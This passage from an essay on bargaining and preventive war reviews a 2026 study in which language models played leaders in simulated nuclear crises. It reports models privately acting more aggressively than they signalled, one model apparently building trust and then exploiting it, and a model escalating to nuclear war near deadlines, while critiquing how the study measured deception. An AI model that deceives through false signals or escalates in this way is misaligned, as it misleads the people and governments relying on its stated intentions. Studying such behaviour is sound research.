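Finally, rapid progress can make an accurate estimate obsolete. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities may jump suddenly as developers add computing power, or accelerate as AI helps to improve AI. Better information doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because a state that can reliably forecast that a rival is about to pull ahead has a reason to attack now. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to prevent such a shift in power.

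Speed matters more here than the size of the change. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that states can often manage a gradual shift in power by bargaining. Fearon's original condition for a preventive attack shows why. With the values used earlier, B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.6 to 0.72. If the same rise takes two periods and passes through 0.66, B doesn't attack in either period, because A can compensate B along the way. The best reply to the worry about rapid growth is therefore that rivals may keep pace with each other, or may agree to grow slowly enough to bargain over the changes. Such an agreement would require each to verify the other's progress, which again raises the problem of measurement.

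### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers can simulate crises with AI players, whereas they cannot rerun the Cuban crisis with different information. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, while others could run for up to 40.

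On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a number, such as 80 for major conventional operations, 450 for limited nuclear use and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. An action matched the signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

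| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Forecasts within 50 points of rival's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 51% |

The mismatches, which Payne treats as a measure of deception, measure it only roughly. A model that announced major conventional operations but moved to nuclear signalling, at 125, would count as having kept its word. The mismatches may also overstate deception. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, so some actions that exceeded their signals may not have been the model's choice. According to Payne's detailed description of the game, a model saw its rival's signal only after both had acted, so a false signal could damage or build a reputation but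 couldn't mislead the rival on the turn it was sent.

Payne claims that Claude built trust when little was at stake and then exploited it. Claude's signals matched 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had signalled. Grouping turns by the action taken produces some of this pattern automatically, because a very aggressive action is more likely than a mild one to exceed the signal before it. Grouping them by signal would better test what a rival could have learned from Claude's signals. The claim may still be right, because Claude's written reasoning includes plans to go further than it predicted its opponent would.

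The stronger finding is that rivals who relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint were badly surprised. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its average action rose from 78 to 200 points. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it announced, and predicted a conventional offensive on what turned out to be the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

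Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but allows that it may not have done so deliberately. On the final turn, though, GPT-5.2 announced exactly the action it chose. Its rival mistakenly extrapolated from a period when less was at stake, an error DiGiovanni warns about in forecasts of how AIs will bargain. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in ways besides timing, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

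Other conclusions have less support. Payne found that high credibility on both sides could speed up escalation. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. But GPT-5.2 also rated its own copy as credible, and that game lasted all 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. With only one game of each kind, the safest interpretation is that the effect of credibility depends on what a rival is expected to do.

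No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. The rules encouraged this. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, one side's gain was the other's loss, and the players could not sign a settlement that left both better off. The game therefore lacked the surplus that makes bargaining failure a puzzle, so it tests how models compete under threat more than whether they can find a deal.

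The twenty-one games in Payne's tournament can show that a model's past restraint is an unsafe guide to what it will do under pressure, which matters to any government that takes advice from one. They don't show how often human leaders would make the same choices, and newer models may behave differently. The satellite record covers real governments facing very high stakes over sixty years, but satellites spread alongside nuclear weapons and alliances, and nobody can rerun history to isolate the effect of satellites. A simulation could put the same two models through the same crisis with and without access to each other's instructions. The models in Payne's tournament never had that access, so its results don't show whether reading a rival's strategy would have prevented the nuclear strikes or made them happen sooner.
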